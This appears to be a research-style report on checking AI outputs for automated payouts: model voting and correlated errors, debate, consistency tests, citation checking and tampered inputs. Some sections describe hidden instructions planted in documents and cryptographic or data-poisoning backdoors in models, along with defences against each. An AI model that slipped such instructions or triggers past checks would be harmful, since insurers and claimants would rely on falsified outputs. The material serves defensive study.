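UMA compares its bot with human proposers, whose answers go unchallenged 98.2% of the time. Most challenges concern timing, so only about 0.4% of proposals face a dispute over the answer itself. These figures suggest that people do better than the bot, but they don't measure accuracy, because a false answer can go unchallenged if nobody notices the error. Human proposers can also choose which questions to answer and wait until the outcome is clear.

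### What independent votes would be worth

The case for asking several models rests on the jury theorem that Condorcet published in 1785. If every member of a group is right more than half the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right more often than a single member, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows.

Suppose three models are each right 82% of the time and err independently. The chance that all three are right is 0.82³ = 0.551, and the chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.82² × 0.18 = 0.363. The majority is therefore right 91.4% of the time, with fewer than half as many errors as a single model.

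The insurer would gain even more. Its model wrongly outputs "cancelled" for 2% of the 9,800 flights that departed, which causes 196 false payouts. If it used three independent models with this error rate, the probability that at least two would be wrong about a given departed flight would be 3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³ = 0.0012, which would leave about 12 false payouts.

Independence is a strong condition. If the models' errors are independent, knowing that one model was wrong about a flight doesn't help the insurer predict whether the others were wrong about it too. Researchers test for independence by recording a 1 for each question a model gets wrong and a 0 for each it gets right, then calculating the correlation between two models' lists. The correlation is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if both models fail on exactly the same questions.

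If the models' errors had a correlation of 0.6, two given models would both be wrong about a departed flight with a probability of 0.02² + 0.6 × 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0122. The majority is wrong whenever two of the three models are wrong, so the insurer would make at least 119 false payouts instead of 12.

### Three models with the same documents

Kota tested voting on 1,189 yes-or-no questions from Kalshi, a regulated American prediction market. All the markets closed in May 2025 or later, so the models were unlikely to have learned the outcomes in training. For each question, DeepSeek V3, Meta's Llama 3.3 and an OpenAI model received the same set of up to ten documents. The paper calls the OpenAI model GPT-5 Nano in its description of the method and GPT-4o in its tables, so it is uncertain which one produced the results.

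| Method | Right answers |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's model alone | 82.3% |
| DeepSeek V3 alone | 82.4% |
| Llama 3.3 alone | 81.2% |
| Majority vote | 82.9% |
| Vote weighted by each model's stated confidence | 83.4% |
| Debate, then majority vote | 76.1% |

If the models' errors had been independent, a majority vote would have beaten the best single model by about nine percentage points. The weighted vote beat it by one point, or 12 questions. Kota calls this gain statistically significant, but the tests in the paper compare the voting methods with each other and with debate, not with DeepSeek alone.

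The correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.53 to 0.69. When DeepSeek was wrong, Llama was also wrong 77% of the time, compared with an expected 19% if their errors were independent. Some of this overlap must come from the shared documents, since ten articles that leave out Glen Powell will mislead almost any model. Kota gave the models the same documents in order to compare their reasoning. Models that searched separately might have shared fewer errors, but the study did not test this.

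Voting helped on political questions, where the weighted vote was right 79.4% of the time, compared with 76.2% for the best single model. On 80 questions about elections, it did worse than the best model (91.3% compared with 95.0%), because the other two models sometimes outvoted one that was right.

### Why debate did not help

In the debate version, each model answered alone, then saw the other two models' answers and reasoning and could revise its own. Kota had some reason to expect an improvement, since Du and colleagues had found that debate raised accuracy on arithmetic from about 70% to 95%. Kota attributes the fall to 76% to "persuasive error propagation", in which a confidently wrong model leads another to drop a right answer. Models have no way to check an interpretation of news reports that is comparable to checking a calculation step by step.

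This can happen, but it explains very little of the fall. The models changed only 88 of their 3,567 answers during the debate, 45 from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right. That net loss of two correct answers is too small to explain why debate produced about 81 more wrong outcomes than majority voting.

Nearly all the difference existed before the debate began. In the voting version, the three models agreed on 978 questions and were wrong on about 114. In the debate version, their first answers agreed on 1,002 questions and were wrong on about 198. The two versions used different prompts, and the debate version's first prompt told the models to rely only on the evidence provided. That may have made them less likely to infer that an event had happened when no article confirmed it. Kota did not test this explanation, so the study is weak evidence about the effect of debate.

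In controlled experiments, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025, *Debate or Vote*) ran five copies of the same model on seven sets of questions to separate the effect of voting from the effect of discussion. With a small Qwen model, average accuracy was 72.1% for a single copy, 76.9% for a majority vote without discussion, and 73.8% for the best form of debate. With a Llama model, the figures were 62.0%, 72.4% and 69.9%. Most of the gain that other researchers had credited to debate therefore seems to come from asking the model several times and taking the majority answer.

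Choi and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, debate does not improve the average answer. They treat a model's belief as a tally. Suppose the tally has three marks for the right answer and two for the wrong one, so the model is right with probability 0.6. The model then receives an answer from another model with the same belief and adds a mark for that answer. The tally becomes four to two with probability 0.6 and three to three with probability 0.4. The average chance of being right is still 0.6, because 0.6 × 4/6 + 0.4 × 3/6 = 0.6.

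The proof assumes that models count answers without evaluating the reasons for them. Debate can help if correct reasoning is more persuasive than incorrect reasoning, which may be why debate worked for arithmetic. Choi and colleagues improved their results by changing the debate so that correct answers had more influence.

In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) had three copies of a model debate questions. In a control condition, the copies reconsidered the same questions for the same number of rounds without seeing each other's answers. When a model was about to change its answer, the researchers forced it to choose before it had written any reasoning of its own. With Qwen3.5-9B, the forced choice already matched the answer the model later switched to in 65% of cases in the debate, compared with 22% in the control condition. Much of the reasoning that followed therefore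 seems to have elaborated on a choice the model had already made.

Debate among three copies of a model raised accuracy over a simple vote by about one percentage point for two of the three models and by less for the third. But unanimous wrong answers were 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more common than in the control condition. In longer debates, the three copies together provided little more than one independent opinion.

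Several smaller results support this. In a debate between three copies of a small model in *SLMJury* (2026), the copy that was right gave in to wrong arguments in 35% to 40% of the cases that began with a disagreement. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) found that models in a correct majority almost always kept their answer, but often failed to correct themselves when the majority was wrong. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025), promising a reward for correct answers did not significantly reduce changes from right to wrong, and in many cases there were more of them. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) reports that some groups of small models confidently agreed on false claims, and that who could communicate with whom made little difference to what a group concluded.

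Debate among the models can also hide their initial disagreement from the insurer. When two models output "cancelled" and a third outputs "not cancelled", the disagreement is a reason to check the flight. After a debate, all three may output "cancelled", and the insurer no longer sees that reason. If the insurer uses debate at all, it should store the answers each model gave before it.

### How many votes is a panel worth?

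Shared errors are also common outside prediction markets. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice exam questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random. In a second collection of 349 models, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices. Models from the same company shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even if they came from different companies and had different designs.

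When two models both get a yes-or-no question wrong, they give the same answer. So a vote on such a question can help the insurer only if its models are wrong about different flights.

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but a vote can't identify which one.

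Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, expresses this redundancy as a number of *effective votes*. For *k* models whose errors have an average correlation of *r*,

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Kohli asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine models were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, adding more models could not raise this number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Nine equally accurate models with independent errors would have been right 99.99% of the time when they all agreed.

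The reference answer in this test was the majority view of 100 people, and a third of the sentence pairs came from the pairs people disagreed about most. Some of the models' answers that were marked wrong may therefore be defensible readings. This matters less for the insurer, because whether a flight departed is seldom a matter of interpretation.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested more recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. The models picked the better of two responses in cases where a reference answer existed. On the main set of questions, these three models were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56.

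| Panel | Average error correlation | Effective votes | Panel compared with its best member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kota's three models | 0.60 | 1.4 | Slightly better |
| Kohli's nine models | 0.33–0.39 | 2.2–2.5 | About equal on one dataset, worse on two |
| Hossain and colleagues' three leading models | 0.56 | 1.4 | About equal |
| 21 combinations of model and prompt in *SynthAVE* | 0.36 | 2.6 | Better |

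A redundant panel can still be useful. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a panel of 21 judges that checked product data for online shops had only 2.6 effective votes, yet it outperformed every individual judge. Effective votes measure how much the members duplicate each other, but whether a vote beats the best member also depends on how good the others are. Kota's models were within about a point of each other, so voting did little harm. In one of Kohli's tests, the best model was right 84.2% of the time, but the vote was right only 77.7% because weaker models outvoted it.

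The evidence on whether to choose models from different companies is mixed. *SynthAVE* reports a correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different families. Hossain and colleagues found almost the same correlation between leading models from the same provider (0.40) as between those from different providers (0.42). Pairs of a leading model and a small open model had a correlation of only 0.07. Adding five small models to six leading ones raised the number of effective votes from 1.9 to 3.8. However, this mixed panel was less accurate than the three leading models named above on the main set of questions (91.5% compared with 93.3%) but more accurate on a second set (71.3% compared with 68.0%).

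Mistakes in the reference answers could account for part of the correlation among leading models' errors. If a model is marked wrong on only 8% of the questions, a few wrong reference answers would make up a large share of those errors, and every accurate model would be marked wrong on the same questions. Hossain and colleagues found that randomly changing the reference answers hardly affected the correlation for ten small open-model judges, but those judges made far more errors of their own.

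Better ways of counting the votes don't solve the problem. Kohli tried methods that give more weight to reliable judges, and they closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent votes would have achieved. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find out which errors the models share. The insurer would learn more by checking 100 payouts against the airport's records than by checking 100 randomly chosen flights, because about 50 of the payouts would be false, while each model would be wrong on only two of the flights, too few to estimate a correlation.

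The insurer might benefit more from separate sources of evidence than from additional models. One model could work from the airline's notices and another from the airport's announcements, so an outdated airline notice would mislead only the first. Chainlink proposes combining different models with different sources, but questions whether consensus alone can remove biases models acquire from shared training data.

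### A second model as judge

The insurer could use a second model to judge the first model's answers instead of holding a vote. Researchers often do this to estimate a model's accuracy. Kim and colleagues tested the practice by scoring models against another model's answers, as if those were correct. Each judge overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself because it marked wrong answers correct when they matched its own. It underestimated the accuracy of stronger models because it marked their right answers wrong on questions it had got wrong itself. The overestimate was largest for models from the judge's own company or family.

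Kota's figures give a rough estimate of how many errors such a judge would catch. Suppose Llama's answers are used to check DeepSeek's. DeepSeek was wrong on 209 questions, and Llama was also wrong on 161 of those, so the check would catch 48 errors and miss 161. It would also wrongly flag 62 of DeepSeek's correct answers.

| | DeepSeek right | DeepSeek wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama agrees | 918 | 161 | 15% |
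| Llama disagrees | 62 | 48 | 44% |
| All questions | 980 | 209 | 18% |

The chance that DeepSeek's answer is wrong rises from 18% to 44% if Llama disagrees with it, but falls only to 15% if Llama agrees. An insurer therefore learns much less from agreement than from disagreement.

A judge that received DeepSeek's reasoning might detect mistakes it would have made if it had answered alone. It might also accept a plausible argument for a false answer, as the models in the debates did. The calculation does not cover either possibility.

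### Disagreement as a reason to hold an answer back

Kota proposes using disagreement to decide when to escalate, which means holding back an answer and passing the case to a person. It combines two signals from the independent answers: whether all three models agree, and whether their average stated confidence is above or below the median of 0.91.

| | High confidence | Low confidence |
|---|---|---|
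| All three agree | 563 questions, 97.87% right | 415 questions, 75.42% right |
| Two against one | 46 questions, 56.52% right | 165 questions, 58.18% right |

When the models disagreed, the majority was right 57.8% of the time. If their errors had been independent, the majority would have been right in 82% of such cases. Disagreement is a stronger warning when models share errors, because models that usually fail together tend to disagree on questions that are hard for all of them.

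A rule that escalated only split votes would send 18% of the questions to a person and catch 89 of the 203 wrong outcomes. The models were unanimous on the other 114. If the models had been independent, about 99% of their unanimous answers would have been right, but only 88.3% were. The models' stated confidence helps a good deal in catching these unanimous errors. A system that automatically settled only unanimous, high-confidence answers would handle 47% of all questions and get 12 wrong, leaving people to decide the other 53%.

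Kota chose the confidence cut-off using the same questions used to score the rule, so the rule might do worse on new ones. The models also had to answer yes or no, even when the documents contained no answer. Kota suggests adding a third option for insufficient evidence, which might turn some unanimous wrong answers into disagreements.

Picking out the difficult cases first would avoid running three models on every case, but the wording of a question seems to be a poor guide to its difficulty. Wen and colleagues gave four models the rules of 1,098 markets, half of which later led to a dispute. The best model identified the disputed markets with 57% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers suspect that disputes arise mainly from conflicting reports and changing events, which do not appear in the rules.

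Even the 97.87% rate would not be high enough for the insurer to pay automatically. If that rate held for both cancelled and departed flights, slightly more than half of the insurer's payouts would still be for flights that had departed, because airlines cancel so few flights.

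## Can an output be checked when the right answer is unknown?

Kota could tell that the three models were wrong about Glen Powell because the market eventually paid out on one answer. The insurer runs its model because it doesn't have the answer yet, so it can't check an output of "cancelled" the same way. Software engineers call this the *test-oracle problem*. A test oracle (different from a blockchain oracle) is whatever supplies the correct result for a test, such as a worked calculation or an expert. Some programs have no test oracle. For example, nobody can list every web page that matches a query, so nobody can confirm that a search engine's results are complete.

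Testers can find errors in a search engine without knowing the correct results. If they add a word that should narrow the search and the number of results goes up, at least one of the two lists is wrong. They can also find a matching page some other way and check whether the search engine returns it. Both approaches work for AI models. A tester can check whether several outputs contradict each other, or compare an output with evidence that the model did not produce.

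### Tests that need no right answer

A *metamorphic test* changes the input in a way that has a known effect on the right answer, even if that answer is unknown. A *consistency check* asks several related questions and compares the outputs. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) explains the logic behind both. If a relation between the inputs guarantees a relation between the right answers, outputs that break the second relation cannot all be right.

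The insurer could use tests like these:

| Change or extra question | What should happen |
|---|---|
| Put the notices in a different order | The output stays the same |
| Change the number of some other flight in a notice | The output stays the same |
| Add a later notice that the airline has reinstated the flight | "Cancelled" becomes "not cancelled" |
| Ask whether the airline cancelled the flight or delayed it by more than two hours | The probability is at least as high as for "cancelled" alone |

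Suppose a notice lists flight 418 as departed and flight 481 as cancelled, and an insurer's model outputs "cancelled" for a customer on flight 418. The insurer replaces 481 with 672 in the notice and runs the model again. Nothing about flight 418 has changed, so if the model now outputs "not cancelled", one of the two outputs must be false, and the insurer can hold the payment. But the model might apply any cancellation in a notice to the customer's flight. It would then output "cancelled" both times, and the test would not detect the error.

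Probabilities allow a similar check, because the probabilities of an event and its negation must add up to 1. If the model gives a probability of 0.9 that the airline cancelled flight 418 and, in a separate run, 0.4 that it did not, the sum is 1.3. Whatever the correct probabilities are, at least one of the model's two probabilities is off by 0.15 or more.

If the model bought bets at its own probabilities, someone could profit from the mismatch without knowing anything about the flight. They would sell the model one ticket for 90 cents that pays $1 if the airline cancelled, and another for 40 cents that pays $1 if it did not. They would collect $1.30 and pay out exactly $1. The statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that a set of probabilities exposes the bettor to a guaranteed loss exactly when no single probability distribution fits them all. A program that checks for such a loss therefore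 checks everything the rules of probability require of those answers. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes using the theorem to test language models.

These checks are reliable only if the relations they assume are correct. "Did flight 418 depart?" is not quite the negation of "Did the airline cancel flight 418?", because the answer to both is no if the flight is still waiting at the gate. Fluri and colleagues had a language model reword some of their questions, and checked by hand that the meaning was unchanged. Random variation in a model's answers can also look like inconsistency, so the insurer should first measure that variation by asking the identical question several times.

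### Chess engines, forecasts and legal judgments

Fluri and colleagues tried their approach on three tasks where people can't easily mark the answers. One was chess, which the program Leela Chess Zero plays far better than any human. Leela rates each position from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). In a position without pawns or castling, rotating or mirroring the board cannot change who is winning. Yet in 200,000 such positions, it changed Leela's rating by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%, or about 180 positions. In a position from a master-level game, Leela estimated Black's winning chances at 68%, then at 0% after the move it had recommended.

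Giving Leela eight times as much search cut the number of failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. Random sampling also missed many of the worst failures. An algorithm that gradually changed positions to make the ratings disagree found about nine times as many rating differences above 0.75 as random sampling did.

For forecasts, the researchers asked two OpenAI models about events years in the future. They scored each inconsistency from 0 to 1 and counted those above 0.2 as strong.

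| Check | Strong violations, GPT-3.5-turbo | Strong violations, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its negation | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| The same question in different words | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| A quantity that can only rise, or only fall, over time | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule, which links the probability of A given B to that of B given A | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Randomness explained less than a fifth of the strong violations in the rewording test. Negation failures fell to 2.9% when GPT-4 was told to work out the opposite question and answer both together, but rewording failures rose to 17.3%. So passing one check is poor evidence that a model will pass another.

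In the legal tests, GPT-3.5-turbo decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects. In 78 cases (5%), it denied bail but would have granted it if the suspect's criminal record had been worse. A separate classifier predicted whether a case involved a human rights violation. Rewording a random fact seldom changed its prediction, but rewording the fact it weighted most flipped half of its "no violation" predictions. A benefits agency could run the bail test on a fraud classifier by adding a warning sign to a claimant's file and checking that the fraud score does not fall.

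### Newer forecasting and decision models

The forecasts above came from 2023 models, but later models have failed similar checks. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues applied ten checks to eight models. OpenAI's o1-mini, which reasons before it answers, failed the negation check on 58% of questions from forecasting websites. A pair of forecasts failed if it was at least as inconsistent as giving an event a probability of 0.5 and its negation 0.6.

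*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem in a forecaster that combined GPT-5.1 with a news search. The squared gap between 1 and the sum of the two probabilities averaged 0.047, which corresponds to a gap of about 0.22. But *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) reports excellent results for most models on two checks, one of which requires a model to rate bitcoin as no more likely to exceed $220,000 than $200,000. The results may differ because a model that sees related questions together can make its answers match, whereas Yuan and colleagues' forecaster answered each question separately.

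*Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) tested TypeSafe's Jev, a commercial model designed specifically for automated decisions. Jev answers a question with a probability instead of text. The researchers used 160 texts with three possible labels each, and asked both whether each label applied and whether it did not. The two probabilities should sum to 1, and Jev's sums were off by 0.064 on average. For Qwen3.8-27B, a general language model, the average gap was 0.122 when the model stated its probabilities and 0.293 when the researchers took them from the first token of its answer. With the first-token method, Qwen answered no to both the statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs.

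If a model answers no both to "Did the airline cancel the flight?" and to "Did the airline not cancel the flight?", the wording of the decision rule could determine whether the claim is paid. A rule that pays only after a yes to the first question would refuse the claim, while a rule that refuses only after a yes to the second would pay it. Most of Jev's inconsistencies occurred when it was uncertain, so a confidence threshold would catch many of them, but Qwen's first-token probabilities were no more consistent when it was confident. Asking both questions is cheap, since all 3,360 of the researchers' requests to Jev cost less than eight cents in total.

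### Consistent but false

A program that gives every event a probability of 50% will pass the negation and rewording checks without using any information about the world. As Andrews points out, coherent probabilities can still be terrible. De Finetti's theorem guarantees only that some probability distribution fits the answers, and that distribution may be inaccurate.

Making a forecaster more consistent does not necessarily make it more accurate. Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's probabilities until they nearly satisfied a given consistency check. The adjusted forecasts were not reliably more accurate, and they did not reliably do better on other checks. In Yuan and colleagues' comparison, one method removed every inconsistency but worsened the *Brier score* by 4%. This score is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not).

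Yuan and colleagues gave a small language model the forecaster's reasoning on a group of related questions and trained it to reconcile the answers. This improved the Brier score by 9.3% and reduced inconsistencies by 82% to 90%. Without the reasoning, the Brier score improved by only 2.7%, so most of the gain came from information in the reasoning rather than from making the answers consistent.

Consistency can still help with choosing a model. One check tests whether the probability of A, multiplied by the probability of B given A, equals the probability of both. Across the forecasters that Paleka and colleagues tested, inconsistency on this check had a correlation with the Brier score (higher is worse) of 0.92 for questions from forecasting websites and 0.71 for questions based on news articles. The simple negation check had correlations of 0.60 and −0.36, so on the news questions the more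 consistent models tended to be slightly less accurate. Some of the positive correlation may exist only because stronger models do better at everything.

None of these checks helps if the insurer has only the outdated noon notice. A perfectly consistent model will output "cancelled" for every rewording and reordering. It would even pass the reinstatement test in the table above, because its output would change if someone added the later notice to its input. To catch this error, the insurer has to find the later notice.

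### Checking each claim against a source

Comparing an output with outside evidence usually takes three steps:

1. Split the output into separate claims. "The airline cancelled flight 418 on 3 May because of fog" contains one claim about the flight's status on that date and another about the cause.
2. Retrieve sources for each claim, or open the sources that the model cited.
3. Decide whether each source supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither.

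A second language model often carries out the third step, and it can be small. According to *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026), small specialised models such as MiniCheck match large ones at judging whether a source supports a claim, at a fraction of the cost.

The "neither" option serves the same purpose as the "insufficient evidence" answer that Kota proposes. On the Glen Powell question, a claim checker would have found no passage stating that he would not host, and the system could have waited. Some checkers combine "contradicts" and "neither" into a single "unsupported" label. The insurer would want them kept separate, because it would need to search further for a flight that no source mentions but not for one that a source lists as departed.

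*DeepFact* (2026) tested such checks on claims from long research reports. It found that simple checkers label a true claim unsupported when their search fails. More elaborate research systems find more evidence, but they count a source as support even when it is only on the same topic. For example, an article about fog closing the airport on 3 May is relevant to flight 418, but it does not establish that the airline cancelled the flight.

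Language models' own citations often have the same fault. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) tested 14 models that search the web and write reports. For the strongest models, more than 94% of the links worked and more than 80% of the cited pages were relevant, but only 39% to 77% of the cited claims passed a check for factual accuracy. Letting the models search more reduced accuracy, perhaps because they had too much material to combine.

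Other tests give different figures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a 2025 benchmark in which the cited page supported the claim 78% of the time for OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% for Claude with search. It also cites a 2026 test on questions from real users, in which the best system scored 65% for citation quality and 68% for factual accuracy. The tests use different tasks and definitions of support, so the figures don't show whether citations have become better or worse. In all these tests, though, between 6% and 61% of citations failed, even for well-known commercial systems. The insurer's model might do better because its question is much narrower than a research report.

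A model that cites from memory may name its sources incorrectly. In *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5*, 49.34% of the model's references on orthopaedic surgery fully matched the records in PubMed, a database of medical research. The count included minor typographical errors but did not measure whether the publications supported the claims.

*When fluency outpaces provenance*, a paper on health information, separates whether a source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it is good enough for the intended use. The noon notice exists and supports the claim that the airline cancelled flight 418, but it is too old to justify a payment at three. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) reports that no current benchmark tests the whole chain from the claim to the reliability of the source. The insurer could cover the missing part by searching for evidence *against* the output,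 starting with anything the airline or airport published after the notice.

### When two sources count as one

If an airline's feed wrongly lists flight 418 as cancelled and two news sites copy the feed, the three reports the insurer finds count as only one piece of evidence because they share a source. Voting among models with shared errors is limited for the same reason.

Suppose a source reports 90% of real cancellations and wrongly reports 1% of departed flights as cancelled. Airlines cancel 2% of flights. After one report, the chance that the airline really cancelled the flight is

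(0.02 × 0.9) / (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.01) ≈ 65%

A second report raises the chance from 65% to 99.4% if its source has the same error rates and its errors are independent of the first source's. If the second source always copies the first, its report would appear whether or not the flight departed, so the chance stays at 65%.

Sources may have copied if they contain identical sentences, rely on the same news agency or publish within seconds of each other. Shared mistakes are particularly good evidence, because independent sources will often agree on the truth but are unlikely to print the same wrong departure time. An insurer could look for such mistakes in past reports and count sources that share them as one. More simply, it could choose sources that learn about flights in different ways, such as the airline's announcements and receivers that pick up aircraft radio signals.

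### Deliberately falsified inputs

The errors discussed so far have been accidental, but people have a reason to falsify a web page, photograph or sensor reading once a payment depends on it.

| Falsified input | Checks that could reveal it | What could still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Planted web page | The history of the site and the page; confirmation from someone who observes the flight directly | A false report on a normally reliable site |
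| Altered image | A record of its origin and edits; a search for earlier copies; details that contradict the claimed time or place | An unaltered photograph of a staged scene |
| Tampered sensor | Neighbouring sensors; other readings that should change at the same time; limits on how fast a value can change | A slow drift within the normal range |
| Instruction hidden in a document | Comparison of the text a person sees with the text the model receives; a second run without the document | A false statement that contains no instruction |

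*Provenance records* store where an input came from, when the insurer retrieved it and what anyone has done to it since. Some cameras and editing programs attach such a record to each image, with a digital signature that makes later changes detectable. A missing record proves little, because many genuine images have none and many websites remove them. A record that contradicts the claim is more informative, such as one that dates a photograph supposedly of today's departure board to last year.

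A valid signature, like Oraclize's proofs of origin, does not guarantee that the content is true. Caldarelli gives the example of academic certificates signed by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). A forger can upload a false certificate to a blockchain but can't sign it as MIT, so anyone can recognise the forgery. If MIT made a mistake on a certificate, the signature would still be valid. The insurer is likewise protected against a page that imitates the airline's website, but not against the airline's own mistakes.

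*Source diversity* makes falsification harder because the attacker has to change several records at once. A departing flight leaves traces at the gate, in air traffic data and at the destination airport, and few people could alter all of them. But having several sources is not enough if anyone can create them. Caldarelli describes Orisi, an early Bitcoin oracle that relied on several reporters so that no single one could manipulate the result. The reporters were anonymous, so one person could pose as many of them in a *Sybil attack*. The insurer can reduce this risk by naming its sources in the policy, before anyone knows which flights will lead to claims.

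*Anomaly tests* look for values that would be unusual if the input were genuine. One method from blockchain finance is the time-weighted average price. If an attacker pushes an asset's price from $100 to $1,000 for one minute, the average over the hour is only $115, so the attacker gains much less. But as Caldarelli points out, an outlier can be correct. If the price really falls to $40 for the last five minutes of the hour, the average is still $95, and a contract that uses it will act on a badly outdated price.

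If an airline that normally cancels 2 of its 100 daily flights reports 30 cancellations, someone may have tampered with its feed, or there may be a storm. The insurer can tell which by checking whether other airlines at the same airport are cancelling flights too. An attacker who falsifies a single notice raises the total only from 2 to 3, which no test on totals will detect, so the insurer also has to check individual flights.

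Hidden instructions work because a language model receives commands and evidence as one stream of text. An attacker might tell the model which answer to give in a sentence that human readers of the document won't notice. One defence is to render the document as an image, extract the visible text and compare it with the text that the model received. Another, a metamorphic test, is to remove each document in turn and run the model again. If the output changes when the insurer removes a page that contains no facts about the flight, something else on that page influenced the model.

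The surrounding system can also limit the damage from an instruction that gets through. Allen and colleagues expect defences inside the model to be inadequate as AI systems gain more autonomy, and they also want protection in the surrounding system, such as authenticated data channels. If the insurer's payment program accepts only "cancelled" or "not cancelled" from the model and takes the amount and bank account from the policy, a hidden instruction might cause a false payout but could not redirect the money to another account.

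### Planted faults that tests cannot find

Someone might also tamper with the model itself. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan classifier. The company returns an accurate classifier that contains a *backdoor*, a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key change the output. The company could then tell paying customers which digits of the loan amount to change to guarantee approval.

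Ordinary testing is not designed to find backdoors. If the bank tests the classifier on 3,000 randomly chosen applications and finds no errors, it can be about 95% confident that the classifier is wrong on fewer than 1 in 1,000 ordinary applications. But that estimate doesn't cover applications that an attacker has altered to trigger a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that even better testing won't find some backdoors.

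The construction uses digital signatures and works for any classifier. Anyone can check a signature, but only the holder of the secret key can produce one. Roughly, the altered model checks whether some inconspicuous digits of the input form a valid signature for the rest. If they do, it returns the output the attacker wants. Otherwise it returns the original model's output. To find an input on which the two models differ, a tester without the key would have to forge a signature, which cryptographers believe is infeasible.

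The proof assumes that signatures are hard to forge, that the tester has realistic computing power, and that the tester sees only the model's outputs. Someone who could examine the model's internals might notice the extra calculation. For two simple kinds of model, Goldwasser and colleagues also construct backdoors that no efficient method can detect, even with access to all the weights and training data. The attacker follows the normal training procedure and manipulates only its random numbers. This stronger result assumes that other mathematical problems are hard to solve, and it doesn't cover today's language models.

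The result concerns finding the fault in advance and does not rule out detecting a false output once it occurs. If someone used a backdoor to make the insurer's model output "cancelled" for a flight that departed, the airport's records would contradict it.

The insurer may be able to disable the backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a defence that adds random noise to each input, which can destroy the attacker's small changes. The insurer has to know roughly how large those changes can be, and an attacker who knows what kind of noise to expect can prepare for it. Further training is less promising, since the signature-based backdoors can survive it. The insurer could also verify the whole training process, including its random numbers, but this takes much more computation than normal training and is hard to do if the insurer relies on the expertise of the company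 that trains the model.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that data poisoning, a common kind of attack, can't achieve this level of secrecy. The attacker adds misleading examples to the training data so that the model learns to respond to a trigger. If the labels on those examples are the model's only source for the secret rule that defines the trigger, the model has to learn the rule from them. A defender with the model's weights and as many labelled examples could repeat the training and learn the same rule. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker can't install it.

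Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights fit this pattern. When the secret was a single position in the text, the attacker's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the rule rose together. With a secret based on a hard cryptographic problem, both stayed at the level of guessing. The argument does not cover an attacker who writes the backdoor directly into the weights or manipulates the random numbers, as Goldwasser and colleagues' attacker does. It also assumes the defender has examples of the trigger, which the insurer would probably get only after noticing some of the false payouts.

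## What does proof that a model ran correctly establish?

An insurer that is satisfied with the model it tested may still not know whether that model produced the word "cancelled". If it buys outputs from another company, it usually receives only text. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) lists what the insurer can't tell from the text: which model wrote it, whether the provider compressed the weights more than advertised, whether it cut the answer short, and whether it made the random choices as promised. A provider that charges for a large model can save money by running a smaller one.

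### Statistical tests for substituted models

In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) compare text from the commercial service with text from a trusted copy of the model. The auditor sends the same 25 prompts to both, collects about ten answers per prompt from each, and counts the positions where two answers to the same prompt have the same token. The test adds the average number of matches between two trusted answers to the average between two service answers, then subtracts twice the average between a trusted answer and a service answer.

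If these averages are 12, 12 and 9, the result is 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. If both groups came from the same model, the three averages would be about equal, so the result would be close to zero. To find out how large the result can get by chance, the auditor compares the trusted model with itself 1,000 times, and flags the service if its result is higher than 95% of the results from those comparisons.

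The *power* of such a test is the chance that it flags a service that really differs. The median power was 77.4% against altered models, including *quantized* ones, whose weights the provider has rounded to save memory. In summer 2024, the researchers tested 31 endpoints, each a particular Llama model at a particular provider, and flagged 11. Chance alone would produce one or two flags. A flag doesn't prove that the provider substituted another model, because a hidden watermark or a badly implemented setting also changes the text.

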